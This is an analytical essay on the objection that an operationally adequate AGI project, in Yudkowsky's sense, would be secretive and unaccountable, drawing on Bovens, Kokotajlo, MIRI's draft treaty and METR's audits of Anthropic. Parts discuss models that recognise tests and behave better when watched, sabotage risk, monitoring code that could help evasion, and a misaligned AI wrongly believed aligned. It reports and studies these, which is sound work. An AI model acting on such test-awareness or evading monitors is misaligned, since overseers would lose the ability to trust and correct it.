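# The objection that an operationally adequate AGI project would be secretive and unaccountable

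## The six criteria for an adequate AGI project

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its builders intend and what is good for people. These can differ, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) notes that "alignment" may refer to the intentions of a developer, a user, a community or society as a whole. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system, so anyone who copies them has the system.

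In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the early alignment nonprofit the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), listed six things that a project needs to build AGI without disaster. A project is operationally adequate if it reaches the level he calls "adequate" on all six. Critics object that such a project would be secretive and unaccountable to anyone outside it.

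### A document from 2017

Yudkowsky wrote the text in November 2017 as an informal reply to an AI researcher who had asked him what a "good project" would look like. Yudkowsky had been complaining that none existed and that researchers who wanted to work for the common good had nowhere to go.

MIRI published the bare list almost at once, in a fundraising post of 1 December 2017 that named the same qualities under the label "strategically adequate" and promised to say more (MIRI 2017). The fuller version followed on 30 May 2022. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in the comments that staff had repeatedly tried to rewrite the document without producing a version they were happy with, so he published it nearly unchanged. The editor's note describes it as a snapshot of Yudkowsky's thinking at a specific time, and reminders of the date appear throughout. Bensinger added that no project existing in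 2022 came anywhere near adequacy on all six criteria.

MIRI's views have since changed considerably. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky was much more pessimistic, arguing that even a handful of well-coordinated projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone a few months or a couple of years later. MIRI now holds that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until someone solves alignment. Its technical governance team has drafted a treaty to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications. The six criteria therefore record what MIRI once thought a project would need. In *Two clarifications about "Strategic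 Background"*, Bensinger corrected the misreading that they were a plan for MIRI to build AGI itself.

### The criteria and their levels

Yudkowsky describes three levels for each criterion, "token", "improving" and "adequate", and sometimes a fourth, "excellent". He did this to accommodate the researcher, and said he tends to see only adequate and not adequate. A project is rated by its weakest part. If a project with "adequate" closure merges with one whose closure is "improving", the merged project's closure is "improving", because the closed part has become a secret group inside an open organisation.

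**Trustworthy command** concerns who controls the technology, including any running AGI, both legally and in practice. At the token level, the people in control at least don't oppose the idea of aligning AGI or want an AGI in every household. At the adequate level, everyone in the command structure, up to the governing board, fully understands how hard and dangerous alignment is. According to Bensinger, in practice non-technical leaders can't interfere and won't object if the technical leaders need to delete the code or abort the project.

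**Closure** is a project's ability to keep its code, designs and insights from outsiders, and from insiders who do not need them. At the token level, nobody formally has to publish, but a researcher who holds back a discovery is told that someone else will publish it in six months anyway, and suffers moderate personal consequences for seeming self-important. At the next level, some of the staff understand why secrecy matters and, with the leadership's approval, form a silo, a group that keeps its work hidden from the rest of the project. Closure is adequate when everyone on the project understands and agrees with the secrecy policy, and information stays in silos whenever some members do not need it.

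**Opsec**, or operational security, covers what others might steal from the project, while closure covers what the project might give away. At Yudkowsky's "improving" level, "your little brother cannot steal the IP": the project encrypts its files and has its siloed members sign non-disclosure agreements. At the "adequate" level, stealing the technology unnoticed must take even a major government a non-routine effort. Every member must pass screening like that for a government security clearance, and the code must run in a guarded server room with no connection to outside networks, not on a commercial cloud. The level above that is military-grade security, which he thought a project could hardly seek without undermining its command.

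Security researchers now have a finer scale, with five levels, which *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses. A system at level 3 can probably stop crime syndicates and insider threats, one at level 4 most standard operations by the leading cyber powers, and one at level 5 most of those powers' top-priority operations. Yudkowsky's "adequate" falls at about level 4, and his "excellent" at about level 5. He says less about people than about machines. One reader, Raemon, pointed out that neither closure nor opsec includes a method for teaching staff to keep confidences or for checking that they can.

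**Common good commitment** is token if the people in charge are not openly talking about how good a dictatorship would be with themselves as dictator. The adequate level requires a substantive moral programme. Its long-run goal is something like "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it knew more and reasoned better, together with care for the rights of all sentient beings. In the short run, he asks the project's people not to do everything that seems to them a good idea, and to put first not destroying humanity "or wounding its spirit with their own hands".

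**Alignment mindset** is the criterion he considered the hardest to meet. At the adequate level, the project understands that building an AGI is mostly a matter of aligning it. Its technical lead has shown the ability to invent deep new alignment measures and has effectively unlimited political capital inside the organisation. The project has written down the assumptions on which its safety depends and keeps checking whether they are true. It aims for the least capable AGI that could stop the next project from destroying the world. Bensinger also had to correct some readers who took "minimal aligned AGI" to mean an AGI with minimal alignment. MIRI wanted maximum effort on safety and as few capabilities as possible, because each added capability is one more thing to align and one more way to fail.

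People without this mindset cannot recognise it in others. Someone with ordinary caution may be unable to identify thinking that goes one step deeper than their own, and someone who sees no danger at all can't tell useful paranoia from empty statements about risk. Yudkowsky said he had no instructions to offer that didn't depend on particular people. As the world stood in 2017, he thought meeting the criterion essentially required trusting him or his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as a partial exception.

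**Resources** are the money, researchers, computing power and unshared insights that put a project ahead of its rivals. His candidate in 2017 was DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, though it would have needed more closure to keep its advantage. In the summary at the top of the document, the required lead is a year or more over less cautious competitors. The "adequate" level is stricter, requiring a lead of two years over anyone else and no obvious way for rivals to catch up even if they tried. The one-year figure also appears at the "improving" level, for a project that can reach an unusual goal a year ahead of the general field as long as DeepMind doesn't go for it first.

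### Why a leak would be fatal

The levels for closure and opsec come from a scenario Yudkowsky called his mainline. In it, a careful project builds AGI, or nearly so, before anyone else. Others will follow, and eventually one of them will be careless. In 2017, MIRI proposed that the first project should use its AGI for some limited task that removes this danger, so that humanity could take its time over everything else.

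Yudkowsky supposed that for at least a year the project would be unable to align its AGI well enough for even the smallest act that would protect the world. During that year, anyone with the code could remove the safety measures, give up understanding the system in exchange for more power, run it without limits and destroy the world at once. A thief might not hold back as the careful project does, and would have a much easier and shorter task.

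Yudkowsky then considered three kinds of leak. If the code reaches the wider world, he argued, ruin follows automatically, with the world turned into paperclips, his stock image for an AI that converts everything into something worthless. If it reaches several intelligence agencies or commercial spies, ruin is extremely likely, because only one of them has to get alignment wrong and each will fear the others. If only the key ideas get out, a rival could use them to build an AGI in less time and with a tenth of the labour, but nobody would be able to align it. He therefore wanted the project to guard its lessons and designs as closely as its code.

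The year and the tenth are guesses, and he didn't explain how he arrived at either. How much the scenario proves depends on two premises. One is that a careful system can quickly be turned into a reckless one, which already has a counterpart in ordinary AI security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that many safeguards reside in the weights, so a thief could strip them out and redistribute an unrestricted version at scale. Today, such a theft would lead to misuse and a lost commercial or national advantage, which is bad but far less severe than the end of the world.

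The other premise is the dangerous year itself, for which there is much less evidence. In the comments on Yudkowsky's document, Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on alignment, described a path to success in which researchers make most of their progress on alignment before anyone knows how to build AGI. If she is right, the dangerous period would be shorter and a leak would do less harm, though a thief who skipped the alignment work would still be dangerous. Even if Yudkowsky is right about the year, the secrecy he proposes may not be enough, because, as another commenter, Ofer, observed, researchers at a project with adequate closure and excellent opsec can still quit and start a rival company with what they have learned. By Yudkowsky's estimate, the ideas alone would save that company nine-tenths of the work.

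The scenario also explains why MIRI wanted a project with enough of a lead to spend substantial time on safety. If the AGI is unsafe to use for at least a year, a one-year lead runs out just as it becomes usable, or earlier, while a two-year lead leaves some margin. Even this looks optimistic given a later estimate by Yudkowsky, which Bensinger quoted in 2022, that the period in which only a very few actors have AGI would last three months to two years in the best case. At the short end of that range, the period would end before the AGI was safe to use.

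The case for closure and opsec therefore depends entirely on the leak scenario, as does most of the case for the required lead. The case for trustworthy command depends on it in part, because leaders who will let their engineers erase the system are valuable mainly if its release would be fatal. Requiring the people in charge to understand the danger would make sense even if there were no spies.

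The need for alignment mindset doesn't depend on the risk of theft either. A project with no rivals and perfect security could still destroy the world by accident, so it would still need somebody who could foresee the accident. Only the advice to build the minimal AGI that stops the next project depends on there being competition.

The criterion of common good commitment rests on a separate argument. Yudkowsky expected the first AGI to be far weaker than a superintelligence, which MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. The AGI's operators would barely be able to run it safely, and it could not defend anyone against a superintelligence. They would therefore have to keep everyone else from building one, which would leave one group with a veto over every powerful use of AI. Their values would then shape the whole future, even if nobody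 tried to steal the code. A reader who rejects the leak scenario can therefore give up much of the secrecy and still keep almost all of the demands about understanding and values.

### Two meanings of transparency

Yudkowsky repeatedly uses "transparency" to mean that people can understand an AI's workings, which is compatible with his document's emphasis on silos. Bengio and colleagues use "interpretability" for the degree to which humans can understand a model's inner workings, and "institutional transparency" for the degree to which an organisation publicly discloses such things as its training data, safety measures and decision-making.

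Yudkowsky is concerned with the transparency of an AI's inner workings. He thought that transparency often trades off against capability, so a project that insists on understanding its AI must accept a weaker one. MIRI called this kind of understanding "white-boxed system understanding" and said that developers should know how their system breaks a problem down, which part is working on what, and how the parts interact. They should also be able to account for all the advanced computation in the system, much as a security engineer can explain why a program has no unforeseen weak points, and should make only changes that preserve this ability. The highest level on Yudkowsky's resources scale, which he labelled "unrealistic", is a project so far ahead that it can choose transparency in every such trade-off and spend ten or more extra years on alignment.

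None of the six criteria requires the organisation to be open to outsiders, and one of them, closure, works against openness. An organisation's openness is also independent of how well its builders understand their AI. A laboratory could publish everything it has about a system that nobody understands. Only the people who build the AI need to have the full account of it that MIRI calls for, so a project could meet all six criteria with an AI that only its makers understand.

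## The objection and its premises

### What accountability requires

In political talk, accountability can mean almost any good quality in an institution, from openness to low costs. The objection needs a narrower meaning, and the standard one comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) by Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. The paper defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, Bovens's word for the person or body that receives the account. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

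Accountability therefore has three parts: information, judgement and consequences. A laboratory that posts reports on its website is transparent, but it isn't accountable unless a particular body has the job of examining them. Bovens also requires that consequences be possible, because without them the actor is only handing over information. Bad publicity or a veto can count as a consequence, as can fines or prison. The examining body doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. Many audit offices, for example, can expose waste but must leave it to parliament to act.

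A forum normally holds an actor accountable for what it has already done. For an AGI project this could be too late, because in Yudkowsky's view the worst mistake would leave nobody alive to hold an inquiry. The project would have to answer for earlier steps, such as a decision to train a stronger system, while someone could still stop it. Such advance scrutiny has a precedent in parliamentary committees, which Bovens notes may make ministers defend their positions before they leave for a meeting in Brussels.

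In a hierarchy, staff answer to managers, managers answer to their superiors, and only the person at the top deals with outsiders. A project can therefore be very strict internally even if its leader answers to nobody. Yudkowsky's criterion of trustworthy command concerns what the people at the top are like and what they understand, but doesn't establish a body they must answer to.

Bovens complains that Americans in particular often use "accountability" to mean virtuous behaviour. A project really committed to the common good would be very accountable in that sense. But its members could make every decision well and still owe nobody an explanation, and critics of the adequate project object to that missing obligation.

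### The argument in steps

The objection can be set out as follows.

1. A project is accountable only if some body outside it gets information about its conduct, can judge that conduct, and can bring about consequences.
2. Closure, backed up by opsec, keeps the information from outsiders.
3. Trustworthy command, as Yudkowsky defines it, keeps outsiders from imposing consequences that the project's technical leaders reject.
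4. A project that outsiders can neither judge nor stop answers to nobody.
5. Nobody should build and control AGI without answering to anyone.
6. Therefore nobody should build AGI in an operationally adequate project.

Accountability needs all of its parts, so either closure or tight command would be enough to destroy it. A legislature that could shut the project down but knew nothing about it would have no basis for deciding whether to do so, and full knowledge would not let it hold the project to account if it had no power to act. A defender of the criteria therefore has to deal with both problems.

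The premise about information goes somewhat further than Yudkowsky's text. He wants to protect technical knowledge, and doesn't mention meeting minutes, the rules about who may use the AI, or the results of safety tests. An overseer would want all of these, and a rival could do much less with them than with the code. But silos are his default, so nothing gets out unless somebody inside decides to release it. Some judgements, such as whether a system is aligned, also depend on the technical secrets themselves.

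The evidence for the premise about consequences is in Yudkowsky's levels of trustworthy command. At the "improving" level, a contract transfers control of the technology from the board to the researchers who understand alignment. At the "adequate" level, the board accepts that the technical leaders may erase the system to prevent its release. At the "excellent" level, no local authority can step in and undo the safety measures. Yudkowsky's example was the government of Iceland suddenly understanding the situation and protecting a project, although he thought that trying to arrange this would probably make things worse.

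These passages all concern one kind of interference, the removal of safety measures. A court that prosecuted the director for fraud would not be removing any. But technical leaders who can resist a reckless order can resist a sensible one by the same means, and they decide which orders are reckless.

"Answers to nobody" is the weakest step. Bovens lists five kinds of forum: political bodies, courts, auditors and inspectors, professional peers, and the public with its interest groups. Closure would shut out peers and the public almost completely, but it wouldn't abolish the courts, and Yudkowsky's "improving" contract would be worthless without a court to enforce it. It would be more accurate to say that, on the technical decisions that matter most, the project answers only to people it has chosen to inform. That is still a serious charge, because accountability in Bovens's sense requires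 an obligation to explain, and a project that chooses whom to inform can usually stop informing them.

### Contradiction, trade-off or likely abuse

People can mean three quite different things by the conclusion, and they need different evidence for each.

A project could meet all six of Yudkowsky's criteria and still report to a small outside body whose members have passed the security screening, understand alignment, and can halt the work. The objection therefore fails on its strictest reading, that the criteria contradict accountability. But the criteria limit who could sit on this body. Anyone who can halt the project shares in what Yudkowsky calls "pragmatic" control, and he requires everyone in the command structure to understand the danger. A legislature fails that test because voters choose its members for other reasons, so the criteria are very hard to combine with direct accountability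 to elected officials.

A more moderate reading is that the criteria trade off against accountability, because everyone who learns a secret might leak it and anyone with the power to intervene might use it badly. This is hard to deny, and the dispute is over how much accountability would compromise the criteria. An inspector who reads test results in a guarded room reduces the project's closure very little, while a televised hearing on the system's architecture would reduce it a great deal.

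The third reading is that the criteria **make abuse likely**, given the kind of people who tend to run such projects. Supporting this reading requires evidence about how people behave. A defender can answer that a project run by abusers fails the criterion of common good commitment and so isn't adequate. This is true by definition, but it doesn't help outsiders, who can't tell an adequate project from a bad one that has copied only the secrecy. The difficulty of recognising an alignment mindset, which Yudkowsky points out, makes the problem worse.

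Yudkowsky also came close to making this version of the objection himself. He advised people not to try to create a single global Manhattan Project for AGI. He thought it impossible to give such a project a trustworthy enough command. If it did manage to align its AGI, he expected the people likely to be in command to create an "s-risk", a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale.

The table below shows how meeting each of the six criteria affects four safeguards. "Conflict" means the safeguard becomes harder to provide, and "help" means it becomes easier.

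| Criterion | External audit | Whistleblowing | Democratic control | Checks on seizing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Not addressed | Not addressed | Conflict | Conflict |
| Closure | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict |
| Opsec | Conflict | Conflict | Not addressed | Help |
| Common good commitment | Not addressed | Not addressed | Conflict | Help |
| Alignment mindset | Help | Not addressed | Not addressed | Conflict |
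| Resources | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Conflict |

Common good commitment conflicts with democratic control because Yudkowsky says that, even at the token level, the project must not be "directly answerable to Trump or Putin", and Trump was the elected president of the United States in 2017. The same criterion helps prevent a seizure of power, since it rules out leaders who would like to be dictators. Opsec also helps by stopping anyone from seizing power with a stolen copy of the AGI.

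Alignment mindset helps an auditor, who could start from the project's written safety assumptions. But it also gives the technical lead wide freedom to act, and it is odd to give anyone that freedom if the worry is that a small group could take over.

Closure is the only criterion that conflicts with every safeguard. Ten of the 24 entries are "not addressed", and Yudkowsky's list mentions neither auditors nor whistleblowers. The list doesn't require a project to protect its whistleblowers, but a project could add protections in many places without lowering its score.

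### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the fullest recent statement of the objection in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project. The essay predicts what AI companies would do unless someone made them act differently, and is not about Yudkowsky's criteria.

In this default scenario, a company trains AGI before 2030 and keeps it secret for some months. Only the leadership, the security staff and a few siloed teams know what the latest systems can do. Meanwhile, the company uses the AGI to automate its own research and builds much stronger successors. Its leaders fear a public backlash and fear that rivals would race harder if they knew. Privately, they may also fear being shut down. Kokotajlo compares this with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly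 because they thought Congress might cut off the money.

A few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the AI is aligned. An equally small group of company leaders and executive branch officials would read their reports and decide what to do. Their decisions would include whether the AI should disobey operators who became corrupt, which side it should take if the company and the government came into conflict, and perhaps whether to accept a slower and weaker design whose thoughts people could monitor.

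Kokotajlo expects company leaders to involve the White House even if their motives are bad. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might close it, but one already involved would regard the whistleblower as a traitor. In Bovens's terms, the official best placed to impose consequences would be helping to keep the project secret.

He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman AI that the people in charge believe is aligned. If the AI really is aligned, those people will have unprecedented power. They might hand it back, but he plausibly suggests that they could fear a trial once the public learned of the reckless decisions they had made in secret, and ask their AIs how to avoid one. If he is right, accountability that arrives only after a long period of secrecy may itself be dangerous, because it gives those people a motive to keep their power.

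The AI Futures Project essay describes one type of misalignment that also bears on accountability. An AI can do exactly what its creators wanted and still produce an unjust society, because the creators were vain, selfish or careless about risk. Technical skill inside the silo would not fix that. Kokotajlo gives rough probabilities for the types in a footnote, but they are of little use because they add up to 95% and two of the labels don't appear in his list.

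#### The gap of three to nine months

Kokotajlo guessed that the public typically heard about a frontier capability about three to nine months after it first existed. He gave no data for this. He expected leaders to try to lengthen this gap for AGI through better security and more silos. They would also need fewer people, because the AI would be doing much of the research. The prediction depends on how companies train AGI. He acknowledged that the system would be very hard to hide if, for example, it had to learn from millions of conversations with customers.

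The gap is shorter than the year or more of secrecy Yudkowsky had in mind, but the two men are concerned with different secrets. Kokotajlo is concerned with whether the public knows that a capability exists, and Yudkowsky with whether anyone else can copy it. A company could announce its AGI on the first day and keep the code secret for ten years. The announcement would tell rivals that AGI can be built, but this reveals much less than the code or the key ideas would.

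#### Why he changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to think that openness about AGI was bad for humanity. He expected it to cause an intense race that someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI aggressively to take power from others. He gives several reasons for abandoning this view.

He now believes the race is happening anyway, and rivals will go about as fast as they can whether or not anyone announces anything. A serious slowdown would need international coordination. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies are doing even if the American public doesn't. The Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

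He had also thought of openness too crudely, as a choice between publishing the weights and telling nobody anything. He now favours a compromise in which the public knows what the systems can do and can criticise the people making the decisions, scientists can study the latest models, and terrorists still can't get the weights. Finally, he had assumed that good people had to get AGI first to stop bad people from seizing power with it. He came to think that even good people would be tempted, and that power need never become so concentrated.

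The argument about espionage is weaker than it looks. The Soviet Union learned about the bomb through spies because opsec failed, and Yudkowsky's "adequate" level is meant to make such thefts difficult. The argument also applies better to China than to other American companies, which probably don't spy on each other as effectively as the Soviets spied on Los Alamos. Detailed disclosures could therefore still show these companies which line of research was working and help them raise money for it. Kokotajlo accepts that openness would let some bad actors learn things sooner, but he thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this harm.

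Kokotajlo's point about temptation is a stronger objection to the adequate project. Yudkowsky would agree that the company in the default scenario is a disaster, since it is secretive but lacks the alignment mindset and trustworthy command. He would want better people in the silo. Kokotajlo replies that better people aren't enough, because the situation would corrupt them. He offers no evidence for this beyond the scenario, and says he isn't confident in his conclusions.

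His remedy also falls short of accountability as Bovens defines it. He wants companies to publish their safety cases and let thousands of outside researchers test their models, which he thinks would multiply the brainpower checking them. But he concedes that the same tiny group would still make the decisions. Outsiders would get information and could pass judgement, but the company would mainly face embarrassment, unless it had broken a promise or regulation about disclosure.

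### Rivals and overseers

One reply to the objection is that closure is meant to keep out rivals rather than overseers. Yudkowsky's text gives this reply some support. He speaks of keeping secrets from "outsiders" in general, but when he explains why, he names the general machine-learning community, spies and competing projects. An inspector who can keep a secret wouldn't strip out the safety measures, as a thief might.

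The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for this reply, because its secrecy was meant to keep information from enemies but was better at keeping it from Congress. This might happen again, because spies actively look for secrets, while overseers usually depend on the project to tell them that there is something to ask about. Kokotajlo makes a related prediction that the White House would bring in few outside experts because each one would be another possible leak.

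An AGI project's overseers can also be its rivals. A government that inspects a project might later decide it wants the technology for its army. Yudkowsky took this possibility seriously, which is partly why he was wary of military-grade security. He also listed the United Nations Security Council, alongside Trump and Putin, as an example of a command that isn't committed to the common good. He didn't want any of them in charge of an AGI project, though they are some of the most obvious candidates to oversee one.

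The reply therefore rebuts the strict claim that closure and oversight can't coexist, but it doesn't show that a closed project would allow oversight. It also doesn't address the premise about consequences, since an overseer can see everything and still have no way to make the technical leaders stop.

### A standard or a plan

Another reply is that the six criteria are a standard for judging projects, not a plan to build one. Yudkowsky said that every project at the time failed this standard, which is, if anything, a reason to distrust those projects. Someone who uses the criteria to judge projects isn't asking anyone to build AGI in secret.

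In 2017, the standard of operational adequacy was part of MIRI's strategy, which Rob Bensinger reproduced in the comments on Yudkowsky's document. MIRI had started from a good long-term future and worked backwards to what would have to happen first. One step was for an operationally adequate project to gain a technological edge in AGI, and MIRI called the whole sequence its "mainline" scenario for success. So MIRI wanted such a project to exist and to win. In 2022 one reader, Mitchell Porter, objected that this meant taking over the world. Yudkowsky also came close to recommending such a project when he guessed that it might be possible to save the Earth if DeepMind closed its research, tightened its security, somehow acquired an alignment mindset and put the closed project under trustworthy command.

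The reply is much stronger today, because MIRI has given up the plan. In its strategy update at the start of 2024, MIRI announced that it had moved its main effort from alignment research to policy and communications, and that it wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It made the change because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because it had found the public and politicians more willing to listen than it expected after the release of ChatGPT and a widely read article by Yudkowsky in *TIME*. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gave the same two reasons.

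By May 2024, MIRI's stated objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. If governments weren't ready for a halt, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. MIRI's 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and favoured an off switch that leads to an international halt. The draft treaty followed in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* restated the case for it in May 2026.

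Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, now use a version of the objection. They warn that on the present course a private company will probably build superintelligence with minimal public oversight, and that perhaps one to ten people would control it. They think this poses a far greater risk of authoritarian rule than anything in their proposal.

#### What the objection still hits

A halt would remove the secret project, at least for a time, but an authority would have to enforce it. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse some of the enforcement measures, such as monitoring training runs and tracking researchers, and that inspections could leak sensitive information. They suggest limiting the risk through narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries.

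At the start, only the United States and China would have that control. They would form an Executive Council to set policy, and either could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the system. Other countries would have to obey the rules but could join the Council's discussions only by invitation. The whole Council would have to agree to inspect a suspected site, so either member could block an inspection on its own soil, although each would also check on the other independently. The technical body would clearly be accountable to the Council, which could recall its director, but it is much less clear to whom the Council would be accountable.

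The treaty would also bring back secrecy, this time by law. It would ban some AI research, including teaching and publishing it. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the American doctrine that information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", even when a private person discovers it. They note that the doctrine's constitutionality is unsettled. For reports on the research ban, they suggest borrowing intelligence agencies' rule that nobody may pass on shared information without the supplying agency's permission. They acknowledge that the rule can apply even to oversight bodies.

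In other ways the draft clearly improves on the 2017 list. It provides for inspectors in data centres and auditors inside high-risk organisations, and it would cancel any contract that stops people from reporting violations. Yudkowsky didn't mention these safeguards, and their inclusion suggests that people who share his view of the danger can accept them. Including them is easier in a treaty to stop AGI, which involves fewer secrets than a project to build it.

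However, the treaty doesn't exist, and Scher and colleagues say there isn't yet the political will for it. Until there is, companies will keep building stronger AI with whatever mix of secrecy and oversight they and their governments choose, and the objection applies to them regardless of what MIRI now recommends.

MIRI says that it would be tragic if humanity never built superhuman AI, and that humanity should build it once it knows how to do so safely. One possible condition that Scher and colleagues give for ending the halt is a "globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution". Such a project would still have to keep dangerous knowledge from thieves while explaining itself to the world. Scher and colleagues leave open who would monitor the project and what the monitors could do if they objected to what they saw.

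## Keeping research closed while letting auditors in

In an external audit, people who don't work for a project examine its systems and claims. This seems like a compromise between closure and accountability, because a few trusted outsiders can learn the secrets and tell everyone else whether the project is behaving well. By late 2026 several AI companies had tried this, mostly with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. These companies sell their models to the public and are much less closed than Yudkowsky wanted, but even they had secrets they wouldn't let auditors publish.

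### What an auditor has to see

Suppose a company says that its new model is very unlikely to sabotage its work. An auditor can start by giving the model questions and tasks. If the model does something dangerous, the auditor knows that it can. If it doesn't, the auditor has learned less, because better instructions or further training might have revealed the ability.

METR's staff were in roughly this position in 2023, when they tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. They couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), and they never had access to the version that OpenAI released. They also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what they found. METR later wrote that nobody should regard it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude.

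This kind of access exposes little because the weights stay on the company's machines. A careless auditor can mainly reveal what the model can do, which helps a rival much less than knowing how to build it. Someone who stole the auditor's login could use an unreleased model, but only until the company noticed.

With access to the model's internals, an auditor can fine-tune it to search for hidden abilities, read its unedited reasoning, and look for signs that it recognises a test. A model that knows it is being watched may behave better than usual, so good behaviour in a test proves little without some check of this kind. The risk of theft depends on where the auditor works. If the company runs the model and the auditor only sends instructions, the weights need not leave the company. If the auditor takes a copy away, the weights can be stolen from either place, and a thief will presumably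 target the less secure one.

**Training data** and training records show what the company rewarded the model for doing. Anthropic once used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might encourage a model to seek power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that its staff had then done a basic check of those by hand. An auditor who only talked to the finished model would not have learned this. But training methods are also much of the recipe for the next model, and an auditor who reads them in a guarded room will still remember them afterward. This is a small version of Yudkowsky's third kind of leak, in which only the key ideas get out.

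An auditor can use the company's code to check that the safeguards the company describes exist and cover every system they should. The code for training models is among the most valuable things a thief could take. The code for monitoring them is worth less to a rival, but it could help someone evade the monitoring.

**Usage logs** record what the model did during real work. Logs of customers' conversations raise privacy problems but contain little information about how to build AGI. The company's internal logs are more sensitive because its researchers now use AI to design the next model, so the logs contain their ideas.

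Finally, auditors can learn from **staff interviews** where to look and what the documents left out. Interviews are hard to secure because nobody can put access controls on a conversation, and employees may not speak freely if their manager is in the room.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Logs, internal memos and interviews are probably more useful than the model's design for checking whether a company followed its own safety rules. But an auditor may need the company's most valuable secrets to find out whether the model is aligned or how soon the next one will arrive.

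### How much six auditors add to the risk of a leak

Suppose that 200 insiders know a project's secrets and that each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a given year, independently of the others. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The chance that all 200 keep quiet for the year is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 81.9%, which leaves an 18.1% chance of at least one leak. Adding six auditors with the same access and the same chance of leaking raises that to 18.6%.

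Six auditors add only half a percentage point to the 18.1% yearly chance of a leak, and the project could cancel that increase by taking six employees off the list. Anyone who thinks, as Yudkowsky did, that a leak would end the world would find even 18.1% unacceptable and would have to shrink the silo long before worrying about auditors. But in a silo of 20 people, six auditors raise the yearly chance of a leak from 2.0% to 2.6%, almost a third more. So auditors add proportionally more risk to the small, very closed project he had in mind.

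The example assumes that auditors are as careful as employees. If each auditor had a 1% chance of leaking instead of 0.1%, the total for the large project would be 22.9%. It also assumes that people leak independently, but one badly protected server can expose everybody's files at once. If each person's odds stay the same but leaks tend to happen together, a leak in any given year is less likely, but one that does happen is more likely to be big. Auditors also share a weakness, their employer's computer network. If that network had a separate 1% chance of a serious breach, the total would rise from 18.6% to 19.4%, so the network would add more risk than the six auditors themselves.

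The biggest omission is deliberate targeting. An auditor who works with several companies is an attractive target for spies, because a single break-in might yield secrets from all of them. METR's *Updates* (2026) lists two security incidents from earlier that year, which METR disclosed in August. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later they systematically probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information either time.

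In February, METR (2026) reported that outside experts advise it on security, that it tests and audits its defences at least once a year, and that it periodically reviews who has access to what. These are sensible measures for a nonprofit, but they are much weaker than Yudkowsky's "adequate" opsec, which is supposed to make theft hard even for a major government.

The companies have thought of precautions too. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October 2026 article based partly on unnamed people who knew about the negotiations, described two under discussion. Lab employees might watch the auditors at work, and an auditor placed in one lab might temporarily have to stay out of the others. Watching the auditors would make theft harder but interviews much less useful. Keeping an auditor out of other labs would limit how much a single breach could reveal.

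The example also leaves out that auditors might improve security. An auditor who finds a security flaw reduces the risk from everybody else, and with 200 insiders, a small improvement would offset half a percentage point of added risk.

### Checking a company's own report

The simplest arrangement in 2026 was for Anthropic to write a report on the risks of its models and let METR criticise it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotage. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions.

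The public version of the report had five redactions. Anthropic said four protected intellectual property and one protected public safety. METR assessed each redaction's scope, the reason Anthropic gave for it, whether it fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether it affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. METR thought that publishing the redacted passages would have harmed Anthropic's interests without telling the public much more about the risk, although part of one passage could have been published with little harm. The redacted material did not have a large influence on METR's conclusions.

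Closed research and outside auditing seem to have worked well together here. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found much of the reasoning weak. For example, Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its employees to judge how much the model could do on its own.

Two details are less favorable to closed projects. METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. A project that kept its AGI secret couldn't offer its auditors that reassurance. METR also didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out of the report information it had given METR only in private letters. Some of that information had changed METR's mind, and in a few cases led it to drop or soften a criticism, so the public saw the milder verdict without all the reasons for it.

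The number of redactions in a report is a poor measure of how much a company has held back, because the company can also leave facts out of the report entirely. In May, METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI automating research. That part contained no specific redactions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), but METR again drew on non-public evidence to judge it.

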